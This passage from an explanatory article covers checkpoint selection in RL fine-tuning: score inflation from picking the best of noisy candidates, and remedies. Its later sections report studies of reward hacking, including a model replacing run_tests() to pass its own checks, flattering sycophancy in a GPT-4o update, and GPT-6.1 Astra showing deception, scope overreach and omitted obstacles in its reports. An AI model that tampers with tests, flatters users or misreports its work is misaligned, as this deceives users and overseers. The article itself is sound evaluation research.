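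That gap seems to leave plenty of room for a good selection rule. To measure how much of the gap a team could close, Chang and colleagues took 60 of the mathematics runs, chose checkpoints using selection sets of different sizes, and tested the choices on separate questions. When checkpoints tied for first, the researchers averaged the results over the tied checkpoints so that an arbitrary tie-breaking rule could not affect the outcome.

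They compared three scores: the share of correct answers, the loss on the reference answers, and agreement. Agreement can be computed without knowing the correct answers. A checkpoint scores higher on it the more often it gives the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints of the run.

| Score used to choose | Gain over final checkpoint, 32 examples | Gain over final checkpoint, 305 to 313 examples |
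|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | −0.31 [−0.71, +0.06] | +0.01 [−0.33, +0.35] |
| Agreement | −0.14 [−0.40, +0.12] | +0.15 [−0.08, +0.37] |
| Lowest loss | −0.75 [−1.42, −0.14] | −0.70 [−1.37, −0.09] |

The figures are percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. Choosing by loss was clearly worse than not choosing at all, which fits the InstructGPT team's experience. A larger selection set did not help, because loss was the wrong measure.

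When checkpoints were selected by correct answers, using about 310 examples instead of 32 improved accuracy by 0.32 points, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.56. The benefit is real, but it seems mostly to have undone the damage from choosing with too little data. On average, the checkpoint selected with 32 examples was slightly worse than the final one, and the checkpoint selected with about 310 was only as good as the final one, which a team could have kept without running the evaluation.

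The interval around the average effect of +0.01 includes gains and losses of up to about a third of a point. This makes a large average gain from selection unlikely in these settings, but it does not prove that selection is useless. Selection helped in 9 of the 19 combinations of model, data and training method and hurt in the other 10.

Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 new runs with questions about everyday reasoning, fixing their plan before training began. When they selected checkpoints by correct answers, using 1,024 selection questions instead of 32 improved the result by 0.87 points. The gain over the final checkpoint was again close to zero, at +0.09 points (interval −0.06 to +0.22).

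The study also measured how much a selected checkpoint's gain is overstated when it is scored on the same questions used to select it. For each of the 75 runs, the team split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint with the most correct answers on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both. The selected checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the final one on the half used for choosing, but only 0.05 points better on the other half. Chang and colleagues call this difference same-item optimism. It averaged 1.29 points over 200 different splits of each run, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.59.

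### Why a large decline makes selection easier

The control experiments and the fine-tuning study can both be right about whether selection is worthwhile, even though their results seem to conflict. To see how, suppose a team has to choose between the last checkpoint and one earlier checkpoint, each of which answers about half of the questions correctly. With 300 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 4.1 points.

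When the two checkpoints differ by one point and either is equally likely to be better, the team picks the better one about 60 per cent of the time. Its losses when it is wrong nearly cancel its gains when it is right. When the last checkpoint is always 10 points worse, the team picks the earlier one 99 per cent of the time and gains almost the full 10 points.

| True difference | Average gain over last, 32 questions | Average gain over last, 300 questions |
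|---|---|---|
| 1 point, either one better | 0.03 points | 0.1 points |
| Earlier checkpoint 10 points better | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

Even 32 questions are enough to get most of the gain when the decline is large, but going from 32 to 300 barely makes a difference when it is small. Testing both checkpoints on the same questions reduces noise, because a hard question tends to lower both scores, but it doesn't change the overall pattern.

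Overoptimisation can produce the larger kind of decline. In the story-writing run that Raychev and colleagues studied, the gold judge would have picked the peak version over the step-460 version about 85 per cent of the time, so a majority of 20 independent comparisons would favour the peak version more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the decline is gradual, it is enough to avoid the late checkpoints.

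These advantages depend on a judge that can detect the decline. If a held-out judge shares the reward model's bias, testing on more questions only makes the team more confident in the wrong checkpoint. This problem could not arise in the control tasks, because the test episodes measured the true reward.

None of these three studies tests the prediction for RLHF, because none trained a policy against a reward model fitted to human preferences. The RLHF experiment that used the MOP detector to stop training early supports the idea that avoiding late checkpoints can help, but it did not measure whether the benefit grows with the size of the decline.

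Researchers could test this directly by training policies against reward models of varying quality, so that some runs decline sharply and others hardly at all. A held-out judge would choose a checkpoint from each run, and people would compare that checkpoint's answers with the last checkpoint's on new prompts. The researchers would need separate human ratings to measure the decline. If they used the same ratings for both measurements, an unluckily low rating for the last checkpoint would exaggerate both the decline and the benefit of selection.

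## How selection inflates scores and hides failures

A team that keeps the checkpoint with the highest score will often keep one that was lucky on the selection questions. The winning score is therefore too high on average, even if the questions are fair and the judge makes no mistakes. The same luck can let a bad checkpoint pass, which makes the failure rate look lower than it is.

### The best of ten equal checkpoints

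Suppose K checkpoints have the same true quality q. Each measured score is q plus an independent, normally distributed random error with standard deviation s. The highest score is then q plus the largest of the K errors.

The largest error is below z standard deviations only if all K errors are. The chance of that is Φ(z)^K, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single error is below z standard deviations. With ten checkpoints, this chance equals one half when z is about 1.5, so half the time the top score is too high by at least 1.5s. The average excess is

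E[highest score] − q = s ∫ z · K φ(z) Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

where φ is the density of the normal distribution. The integral comes to 1.54s for K = 10 and 2.51s for K = 100. Having ten times as many candidates adds only about one more standard deviation, because very large errors are rare.

If a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, its score on a test of 500 pass-or-fail questions has a standard error of s = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points. The highest score among ten such checkpoints is 73.2 per cent on average, 3.2 points above their true accuracy.

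That figure is too large for most real comparisons, because checkpoints of one run usually answer the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every score rises together. This shared error doesn't affect which checkpoint wins, and it averages to zero over many sets of questions, so only the remaining error inflates the winner's score. If the checkpoints' errors have a correlation of ρ, the remaining error has a standard deviation of s√(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, two checkpoints get different results on about 42 of the 500 questions, and the average inflation falls to 1.4 points. Chang and colleagues measured a similar 1.29 points in supervised fine-tuning, though with different numbers of checkpoints and questions.

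The table gives the average inflation for the 500-question test. Its last column shows how often at least one checkpoint would reach the pass bar if every checkpoint's true score were 1.5s below it.

| Equal checkpoints | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, correlation 0.8 | Chance of a false pass, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 13% |
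| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.4 points | 50% |
| 30 | 4.2 points | 1.9 points | 87% |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 2.3 points | 99.9% |

Selection inflates the winning score most when all the checkpoints are equally good. If one checkpoint is 10 points better than the others, it wins whether or not noise raised its score, so selection hardly inflates that score. A sharp decline therefore makes the winning score more accurate and the choice easier, as long as few of the run's checkpoints are close to the best.

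### How failing runs come to look like successes

In the 500-question example, a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 70 per cent is 1.5s below a bar of about 73 per cent. One such checkpoint has a 7 per cent chance of appearing to pass. With ten of them and independent errors, the chance that at least one appears to pass is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50 per cent. If the errors are correlated at 0.8, that chance is about 19 per cent.

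Suppose a team has 20 runs like this, all failures under every definition. If the errors are independent, the team would expect to report about ten of them as successes. False failures don't offset these false successes. If all ten of a run's checkpoints were truly 1.5s above the bar, the run would look like a best-checkpoint failure only if all ten scored below it, which would practically never happen.

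A team that estimates the best-checkpoint failure rate from measured scores is therefore especially likely to underestimate it. In the earlier set of 20 runs, four never passed, so the true rate was 20 per cent. If each of those four had ten checkpoints 1.5s below the bar, about two of them would appear to pass and the reported rate would be about 10 per cent. The endpoint rate avoids this problem because the team doesn't use the scores to choose which checkpoint to judge.

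Requiring several consecutive passes also helps. If errors are independent, the chance that three checkpoints in a row falsely pass somewhere in the run of ten is about 0.2 per cent. This protection is weaker when the checkpoints are scored on the same questions, because an easy set can raise the scores of three neighbouring checkpoints at once.

### Seeds and settings are candidates too

Teams often choose among training settings and random seeds as well as checkpoints. Five settings with four seeds each and ten checkpoints per run make 200 candidates. If they were all equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be 2.75s too high on average, or 5.6 points on the 500-question test. A reader who sees only the winning run can't tell that its best checkpoint was chosen from 200.

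Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem maximisation bias. They studied it by running DQN, an algorithm that learns how much reward to expect from each action, on Mountain Car, a simple simulated driving task. In each of 1,000 experiments, they tried many combinations of settings and picked the one with the highest average reward. About 96 per cent of the experiments overstated how well the best setting really performed.

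That is roughly the frequency to expect when choosing among four or five equally good settings. If there are K settings and each score is equally likely to be too high or too low, the top score is too high unless all K scores are too low, which has a chance of 1 in 2^K. The 96 per cent figure measures only how often the score was too high, so a team can't use it to decide how large a correction to make. The experiments didn't involve language models or human preferences, but the arithmetic of choosing the highest of several noisy scores is the same in RLHF.

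When a team trains with several seeds, one seed's model can really be better than another's, so the team benefits from releasing the best one. But that model's quality is a poor guide to what the next run will produce. Patterson and colleagues make this point when they write that "the seed is NOT a tuneable hyperparameter."

Patterson and colleagues showed how much seed selection can change a published result when they tried to reproduce an experiment with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for robot control. The original experiment had five runs on a simulated running robot. They did 30 and got a lower average and a much wider spread. Adding a period of random actions at the start, which the original paper had not mentioned, brought the average close to the published one, but the spread was still too wide. Keeping only the best five of the 30 seeds brought the results even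 closer to the published ones.

This does not prove that the original team picked its seeds, because both sets of graphs showed the range from the worst run to the best, and that range tends to grow with more runs. For normally distributed results, five runs span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, and 30 runs span about 4.1. The experiment does show how misleading picking seeds could be. The best five of 30 normally distributed results average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean of all 30.

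### Correcting a noisy score

A team can estimate how much of a high score is luck. Let X be a checkpoint's true quality and Z the error in its measurement, so that the measured score is X + Z. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, then

E[X | measured] = mean + (measured − mean) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The mean is the average true quality of the candidates, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If that share is one half, a checkpoint that scores 4 points above average is probably only 2 points better than average.

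Suppose ten checkpoints average 70 per cent on the 500-question test, their scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the best one scores 74. Sampling error accounts for 4.2 of the total variance of 6.25, which leaves about 2.05, or a fraction of 0.33, for real differences. The corrected score of the best checkpoint is therefore 70 + 4 × 0.33, or 71.3 per cent. If the passing score is 73, this checkpoint probably fails, even though its measured score is a pass.

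The calculation changes if the checkpoints answered the same questions. With a correlation of 0.8, only 0.84 of the variance comes from errors that differ between checkpoints, so the fraction rises to 0.87 and the corrected score to 73.5. This makes the ranking much more trustworthy, but not the overall level, because the shared error could easily have moved all ten scores up or down by 2 points.

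Ten scores also give only a rough estimate of the variance, so in this example the fraction for independent errors could plausibly be anywhere from zero to more than one half. A run usually has a trend too, so a checkpoint's neighbours are a better guide to its quality than the average of the whole run. A team could therefore fit a smooth curve to the scores and pull each score towards the curve instead of the mean. The correction is useful as a warning, but it does not replace testing the chosen checkpoint again.

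### When the selection score leads to a worse model

A noisy score can exaggerate the winner's quality, and it can also lead a team to choose a worse model than it would have chosen with less freedom to choose. Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, using small classifiers that sort examples into two groups. They selected training settings, not checkpoints.

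In one experiment, researchers generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier's settings on every one. They scored the settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The average cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the true error, which they could calculate because they knew how the data had been generated, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. This is the same pattern as overoptimisation, with the cross-validation score in place of the proxy reward.

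The problem also appeared on standard datasets. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that had two settings with a more flexible version that had a separate setting for each input feature. The flexible version could reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could not have done worse. On a heart disease dataset, where the flexible version had 14 settings, it got a better selection score but made more errors on the test data, 22.8 per cent against 16.7. The simple version did significantly better on most of the 13 datasets, and the flexible one on only one.

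Choosing among ten checkpoints can inflate a score much less than tuning 14 settings can. The risk grows when a team uses the same few hundred questions to choose the learning rate, the KL penalty, the reward model and the checkpoint.

Cawley and Talbot also measured how much test results improve when the test data have influenced the choice of settings. In one common procedure, researchers choose the settings once using all the data, then split the data into training and test parts to measure the error. This gave a lower error than the correct procedure on all 13 datasets. The largest difference was 1.19 percentage points, on breast cancer data. In a separate comparison on the same data, with proper testing, three learning methods were within about 0.2 points of each other.

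Cawley and Talbot found that a comparison between two methods can be unfair even when both get the same biased treatment. One biased procedure, which reused the typical settings from the first few splits of the data, inflated some classifiers' scores more than others, and did so most when the selection score was noisiest. The RLHF equivalent would be to compare a method with 100 saved checkpoints to one with ten. If all the checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the first method's best score on the 500-question test would be about 2 points higher, on average, even though the method was no better.

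A score that is good for choosing a model may be bad for reporting its quality. A judge that marks every checkpoint 5 points too low still picks the right winner, but it will fail some models that should pass. Choosing the best checkpoint depends mostly on the errors being similar across candidates, while deciding whether a model passes also depends on the average error.

### What an honest score costs

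The most direct remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint on new questions. The new score is right on average because those questions played no part in choosing the checkpoint. A checkpoint that is 1.5s below the bar will still pass a new test of the same size 7 per cent of the time, but selection no longer raises that rate to 50 per cent.

If new questions are too expensive, a team with only 500 could use 250 to choose a checkpoint and 250 to test it, but the standard error of each score would rise from 2.05 to 2.9 points. The test questions also give a fair score only once. If the team dislikes the result and tests its second choice on the same questions, then its third, it is using them to select a checkpoint.

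The equivalent for training settings is to pick the best setting and then run it again with new seeds. Patterson and colleagues recommend this as a reasonable starting point, but point out that it discards the first-stage runs and ignores the chance that the team picked the wrong setting. A team that did ten runs per setting and then 100 with the winner would know very precisely how good that setting is, but not whether another was better.

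This matters for anyone estimating what perfect selection could have achieved, but hardly matters for a team that wants to release a model, because users get the chosen checkpoint whether or not it is the best. On average, the winning selection score overstates the best checkpoint's quality and the new test score understates it, so its true quality lies between the two averages.

Patterson and colleagues propose a way to estimate how uncertain the choice is without extra training. They draw random samples from the existing runs, with repeats allowed, pick the winner in each sample and measure how much the winning scores vary. However, as their main text describes it, the method records each winner's score from the same sample used to pick it, so the average of those scores is still too high. A team could avoid this by scoring each winner on the data left out of its sample, about 37 per cent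 of the total.

Nested splits make better use of a limited set of questions. The team divides 500 questions into five groups of 100, chooses a checkpoint using four groups, and tests it on the fifth. It repeats this until each group has served as the test, then averages the five results. Every question is used for both choosing and testing, but never in the same round. Because the five rounds may choose different checkpoints, the average measures how well the selection rule works, not the quality of any one model. It also slightly underestimates how well the rule would work with all 500 questions, since each choice uses only 400.

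Nesting required Cawley and Talbot to tune the classifier again for every split, which took a lot of computing time. It takes much less time with saved checkpoints, because the team has to generate and judge each answer only once and can then split the scores in as many ways as it likes. To estimate a failure rate, the team still has to train several runs and choose a checkpoint separately within each.

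Fixing the selection rule in advance takes no extra work, but how much it helps depends on the rule. If the team commits to step 600 before seeing any scores, the score isn't inflated because no selection takes place. Committing to the checkpoint with the highest score leaves that score as inflated as before, and prevents only the extra inflation that comes from trying several rules and reporting the one that looks best. A fixed rule also reduces flexibility, since a team that has committed to step 600 must either keep a model that collapsed at step 500 or break the rule.

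### New questions don't fix a biased judge

These remedies address luck in the choice of questions, but not the judge's systematic mistakes, which also affect scores on new questions.

Suppose the true quality of ten checkpoints varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's bias varies between checkpoints by the same amount, independently of quality. Even with unlimited questions, the checkpoint with the highest score will appear about 2.2 points better than average. Only half of that lead is real, and the rest is judge error that more questions marked by the same judge won't remove.

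In RLHF the errors may be worse than this. If the judge shares some of the reward model's biases, its errors can grow during training, and selection will then favour late checkpoints.

In the example, a second judge whose biases are unrelated to the first judge's would score the chosen checkpoint about 1.1 points above average, which is the true figure, but one with the same biases would repeat the first judge's error.

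### Does early stopping optimise two proxies?

If selection can favour a judge's errors, stopping on a second reward model might seem no safer than training on it. A debate about this began on LessWrong in late 2022, under a post by LawrenceC about shard theory, an account of how reinforcement learning shapes what an AI system values. LawrenceC had argued that reinforcement learning selects for systems that get high reward, which makes reward hacking likely. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, objected that developers don't want reward hacking and will design their training to avoid it.

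LawrenceC replied that developers need some way to decide when training has gone wrong. If they use early stopping, they will probably stop when a second proxy reward is high. He argued that this still selects for the sum of the two proxies.

Alex Turner, who started shard theory with Quintin Pope, disagreed. In reinforcement learning, gradients change the model's weights to raise the reward. No gradient flows through a stopping signal, so training never pushes the model towards answers that raise that signal. Turner called reinforcement learning and early stopping "mechanistically different processes". He also argued that stopping involves very little selection. Choosing among 12 runs with different seeds supplies at most log₂ 12 bits of information, or about 3.6.

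Turner is right about the mechanism. Training on the sum of two rewards pushes the model towards answers that score well on both, including answers that exploit errors in both. Early stopping only selects among the models that training on the first reward has already produced. Even within the same run, choosing the checkpoint with the highest second reward can give a different result from choosing the one with the highest sum. If one checkpoint scores 2 on each reward and a later one scores 3 on the first and 1.5 on the second, the earlier checkpoint has the higher second reward, but the later one has the higher sum.

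Counting bits also supports Turner, at least for a single choice. In the earlier PPO example, the policy at its peak had a KL of 20 nats from the starting model, or about 29 bits per response. A single choice among 12 candidates adds less than 4 bits for the whole model. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that training applies far more pressure than selection does.

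Still, 4 bits are enough to distort an evaluation. The highest-scoring of 12 equally good candidates scores 1.63s too high on average, or 3.3 points on the 500-question test if errors are independent. LawrenceC was right that the stopping signal, including its errors, influences which model is kept. Selection among 12 candidates is too weak to create a policy that thoroughly exploits the second reward, but it can easily pick one whose score on that reward is too high.

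His argument gets stronger when a team selects repeatedly. If a team trains 12 versions, keeps the one with the best second score, trains 12 more from there, and does this 20 times, its choices could supply up to 72 bits. The process would look much more like optimising the second proxy, even though no gradient flowed through it. A team that spends months adjusting its rewards and settings to improve the same evaluation is doing something similar.

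Neither LawrenceC nor Turner offered experimental evidence. Another commenter suggested training two reward models on different samples of preferences from the same gold model, using the first to train the policy and the second for early stopping, and measuring the result with the gold model. To settle the disagreement, the experiment would also need policies trained on the sum of the two rewards. Those policies should exploit the second reward model about as much as the early-stopped ones do if LawrenceC's description is accurate, and much more if Turner's argument is right.

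## Faults that a good average score can hide

Even an accurate average score on new questions can rise while some answers get much worse. Suppose a judge scores answers to the same 100 questions from two checkpoints on a ten-point scale. If 95 answers improve by half a point and the other five fall by four points, the average rises by 0.275 points, and a rule that selects by average keeps the later checkpoint. Users lose little if those five answers have only become dull, but if they now contain dangerous medical advice, the team should have kept the earlier checkpoint.

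### Following single prompts between checkpoints

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) looked for hidden declines by comparing answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, and were trained with PPO, DPO, or a version of PPO that lowers the reward when the reward model is uncertain. Two commercial models, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The data cover 61 sets of checkpoint measurements and 64 prompts, which give 1,920 before-and-after comparisons.

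Each comparison's label depends on which way the proxy reward and the first judge's score moved. The table shows the counts for "aggressive PPO", which had no KL penalty.

| Proxy reward | Judge's score | Label | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
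| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| Only one of the two changes | | Mixed or ambiguous | 126 |

Reward hacking occurred in 37 of the 256 comparisons (14.45 per cent), the highest rate in any setting. The uncertainty penalty lowered the rate to about 11 per cent, but the confidence interval for the reduction includes zero.

One prompt asked about tax software. At step 1,000 of a run with the uncertainty penalty, the answer named H&R Block and TurboTax. At step 1,200, it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy reward rose, but the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

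In 3 of the 12 settings, the checkpoint averages never showed reward hacking, although individual prompts did. In one of those three, only 1 of 128 comparisons was labelled as hacking, so it is weak evidence. In the other two, 7 and 9 per cent of comparisons were. Aggressive PPO between steps 600 and 1,000 is the most awkward case for checkpoint selection. The judge's average score rose, so a team selecting by that score would prefer step 1,000, yet 12 of the 64 prompts had a higher proxy reward and a lower judge's score than at step 600.

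### How many of these declines are real

Abahana counted any change larger than a hundred-millionth of a point, so a judge that happens to give the same answer a 7 once and a 6 another time can produce a decline without any change in quality. Each judge rated each answer only once, and no people rated the answers, so the data are not enough to separate real declines from noise.

The counts look much like noise. Both scores moved in 120 of the aggressive PPO comparisons. If they had moved independently, with up and down equally likely, each of the four combinations of up and down would have occurred about 30 times. The actual counts were 26, 37, 27 and 30. The 37 were labelled hacking, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 9 per cent of the time.

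The evidence that hacking concentrates on certain prompts has the same weakness. Abahana found that 38 of the 64 prompts received the hacking label more than once. But if the study's 127 hacking labels had been spread across prompts at random, about 39 prompts would have received it more than once.

Raising the minimum change to 0.1 points reduced the hacking labels from 127 to 105. This mostly filtered out small changes in the proxy reward, because the judges' scores usually change by a half or whole point. A better test would sample several answers to each prompt from each checkpoint and rate every answer more than once. If the answers to a prompt are worse on average across those samples, the decline is probably real.

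The checkpoint averages were not much more reliable. In 14 of 31 comparisons between consecutive checkpoints, the two judges' averages moved in opposite directions. Most of these disagreements involved tiny changes, and only five remained after Abahana ignored changes below 0.05 points.

The labels also depend on how an answer's score changes between checkpoints, not on whether it clears a pass bar. An answer that drops from 9 to 8 can count as reward hacking although it is still good, while an answer that scores 2 at both checkpoints cannot. The tax answer was plainly bad, so real failures did occur. But the 14.45 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often a checkpoint gives unacceptable answers, and without repeated seeds it is weak evidence of what another run would do.

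Abahana also trained a classifier to predict hacking labels from measurements taken at the earlier checkpoint. Its reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 180 of the 576 test comparisons, including 30 of the 38 hacking cases. Picking 180 at random would have caught about 12.

Part of that success may be due to chance. The strongest predictor of hacking was a high judge's score at the earlier checkpoint, and a low proxy reward also raised the predicted risk. When chance has pushed the score up and the reward down, the score tends to fall and the reward tends to rise at the next measurement, and that combination is labeled as hacking. The classifier was also trained on comparisons from the same prompts and runs as its test data, so there is no evidence yet that it would work on a new run.

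### Correct answers that tamper with the test

Coding tasks give clearer evidence because a program can check whether an answer cheats. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of methods for preventing reward hacking, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on programming problems. It used GRPO with rewards based on tests, not on a reward model fitted to human preferences.

The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but not that a flaw in the setup let the model replace that function with its own version. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, it found the flaw and was hacking regularly by about step 80 to 100 of 200.

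By the end of training, 79 per cent of the answers in the evaluation were hacks, meaning the code failed the real tests and passed only the model's own version of them. In another 14 per cent, the code was correct but the model had replaced the test anyway.

The training reward counts both groups as successes, so using it to choose a checkpoint favours a late one full of hacks. Scoring with protected tests removes the 79 per cent but still counts the 14 per cent as good answers. To catch the 14 per cent, a team has to check whether the code interferes with its own evaluation as well as whether it solves the problem.

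Tampering with the test while giving a correct answer may also be an early sign of trouble. In one set of runs, the researchers used a perfect detector to remove every full hack from the training updates. The model still tampered more and more often while giving correct answers, and its rate of full hacking rose slowly to 0.9 per cent. Penalising the hacks kept the rate near zero.

Averaging over runs can also hide a fault. With a penalty based on a detector that was right 90 per cent of the time, the three runs averaged 15 per cent hacking, but only one had learned to hack. Across the benchmark, most runs ended with either almost no hacking or 40 to 60 per cent. An average of 15 per cent matches neither outcome, and a team that trained once could have got either.

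In the runs where hacking took hold, the detectors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy between the start and end of training. In one of these runs the answers grew unusually long, and the detector, a language model used as a judge, was worse at spotting hacks in long answers. There were too few of these runs to establish the cause. Even so, a team should check its chosen checkpoint with a detector that had no influence on training, for the same reason that it should not choose the checkpoint by the training reward.

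*Steering RL Training* measured hacking but not whether the model behaved badly in other ways. On that question, it cites Anthropic's research on its production reinforcement learning, which found that hacking could generalise into wider misalignment. An accurate penalty for hacking and inoculation prompting each reduced this spread. Inoculation prompting presents the exploit during training as something the developers want, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit.

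According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic did not measure how much the inoculated models still hacked without the inoculation prompt. In the Qwen3-4B experiments, some inoculated runs almost completely learned to hack. A checkpoint can therefore pass a test for general misalignment and still hack often, and it needs a separate test for hacking.

### Exploits too rare to appear in a test

If reward hacking becomes common around step 80, an ordinary evaluation of the checkpoint from step 60 may miss its exploits because they are still too rare. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate how likely such exploits are before they become common.

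The researchers used importance sampling, a way of estimating a rare event by making it happen more often and then correcting for the interference. They started the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, let it finish, and counted the exploits. Each exploit then received the weight

p(opening) / q(opening)

where p is the probability that the model would have written that opening unprompted and q is the probability under the method that supplied it. If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, an exploit counts as only one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

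The openings have to be text the model would plausibly write, because otherwise p is tiny. EleutherAI got them from a second copy of the same model, fine-tuned on exploits without the reasoning. When this copy was asked to reason, its reasoning often led towards cheating, in words close to those the original would use.

The team tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model, while teaching it exploits through supervised fine-tuning. They compared the method's estimates with exploit rates measured directly from many ordinary answers.

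| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first estimate is too low by a factor of about 100,000, so a low estimate is no reason to trust a checkpoint. The last estimate is impossible because it is above 100 per cent, which can happen when a few heavily weighted exploits push up the average. Direct testing can also miss exploits. At the rate measured at checkpoint 1, a test of 500 answers would contain none about 86 per cent of the time.

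The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the 6 cases in which an exploit's rate later passed 10 per cent from the 10 in which it did not. But 8 of those 10 came from control models that had never been trained on exploits, and EleutherAI considers the task too easy. The test exploits differed in kind from those in the training data but were very similar in style and format. In reinforcement learning, a model may discover exploits that nobody is looking for.

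The method missed so much early on partly because the first exploits seemed accidental. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning for 35 of the 56 exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, this was true of only 32 out of 192. A team that searches the reasoning for signs of intent would miss most exploits at the stage when an early checkpoint looks most attractive.

### GPT-4o and a test that shared the training signal

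Companies also have to decide whether a model with good scores is fit to release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. It generally scored well on prepared test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good scores more weight than the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

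The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, along with users' preferences and patterns of use. If people reward agreeable answers in the training data, they will probably reward them in an A/B test too. The test was therefore a weak check on this fault, however many users took part.

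Testing the changes separately didn't reveal the problem either. Each had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI suspects that combining them caused the problem. The final model has to pass the tests itself, regardless of how each change scored separately.

The testers were right this time, but one case cannot show how often such doubts are justified. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems on qualitative evidence, even when A/B results are good. This policy will catch some bad models, though it will presumably also hold back some good ones.

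Withdrawing the update meant returning to the previous release, not to an earlier checkpoint of the same run. The case is evidence about what evaluations can miss, but it does not show that quality rose and then fell during training.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and improvement in the wrong place

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October that was meant to carry out complex tasks with little human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

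The model had become more persistent when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. A single score that combined persistence with honest reporting could have gone up. OpenAI could see the problem because it measured the two separately and did not let a gain in persistence make up for a failure in honest reporting.

Some of the relevant tests exist only because of earlier failures. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6.1's predecessor, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI built the test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The trouble with GPT-6.1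 a few weeks later is a reason to repeat such tests on every candidate, since a good result for one version may not carry over to the next.

OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. No public information shows whether an earlier checkpoint would have passed, so the case is not evidence for or against early stopping.

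In November OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model had similar faults. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that it matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI evidently tolerates some declines in honest reporting but not others. The difference could be severity, but outsiders cannot check that without knowing the limits and the scores.

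### What a checkpoint has to pass

A checkpoint can rescue a run from the label "failed" only if it meets limits on serious faults as well as a bar for average quality. Let f_j(t) be the share of answers at checkpoint t that show fault j, and c_j the largest share the team will accept. The checkpoint passes if

q(t) ≥ b, and f_j(t) ≤ c_j for every fault j

Under these conditions, a checkpoint with too high a fault rate fails however good its average score is, so a run may have no checkpoint to select. Suppose the run in the opening example is good enough on average at steps 400, 600 and 800, but its answers become too sycophantic from step 600. Only step 400 passes. If sycophancy were already over the limit at step 400, no checkpoint would pass and the run would be a best-checkpoint failure.

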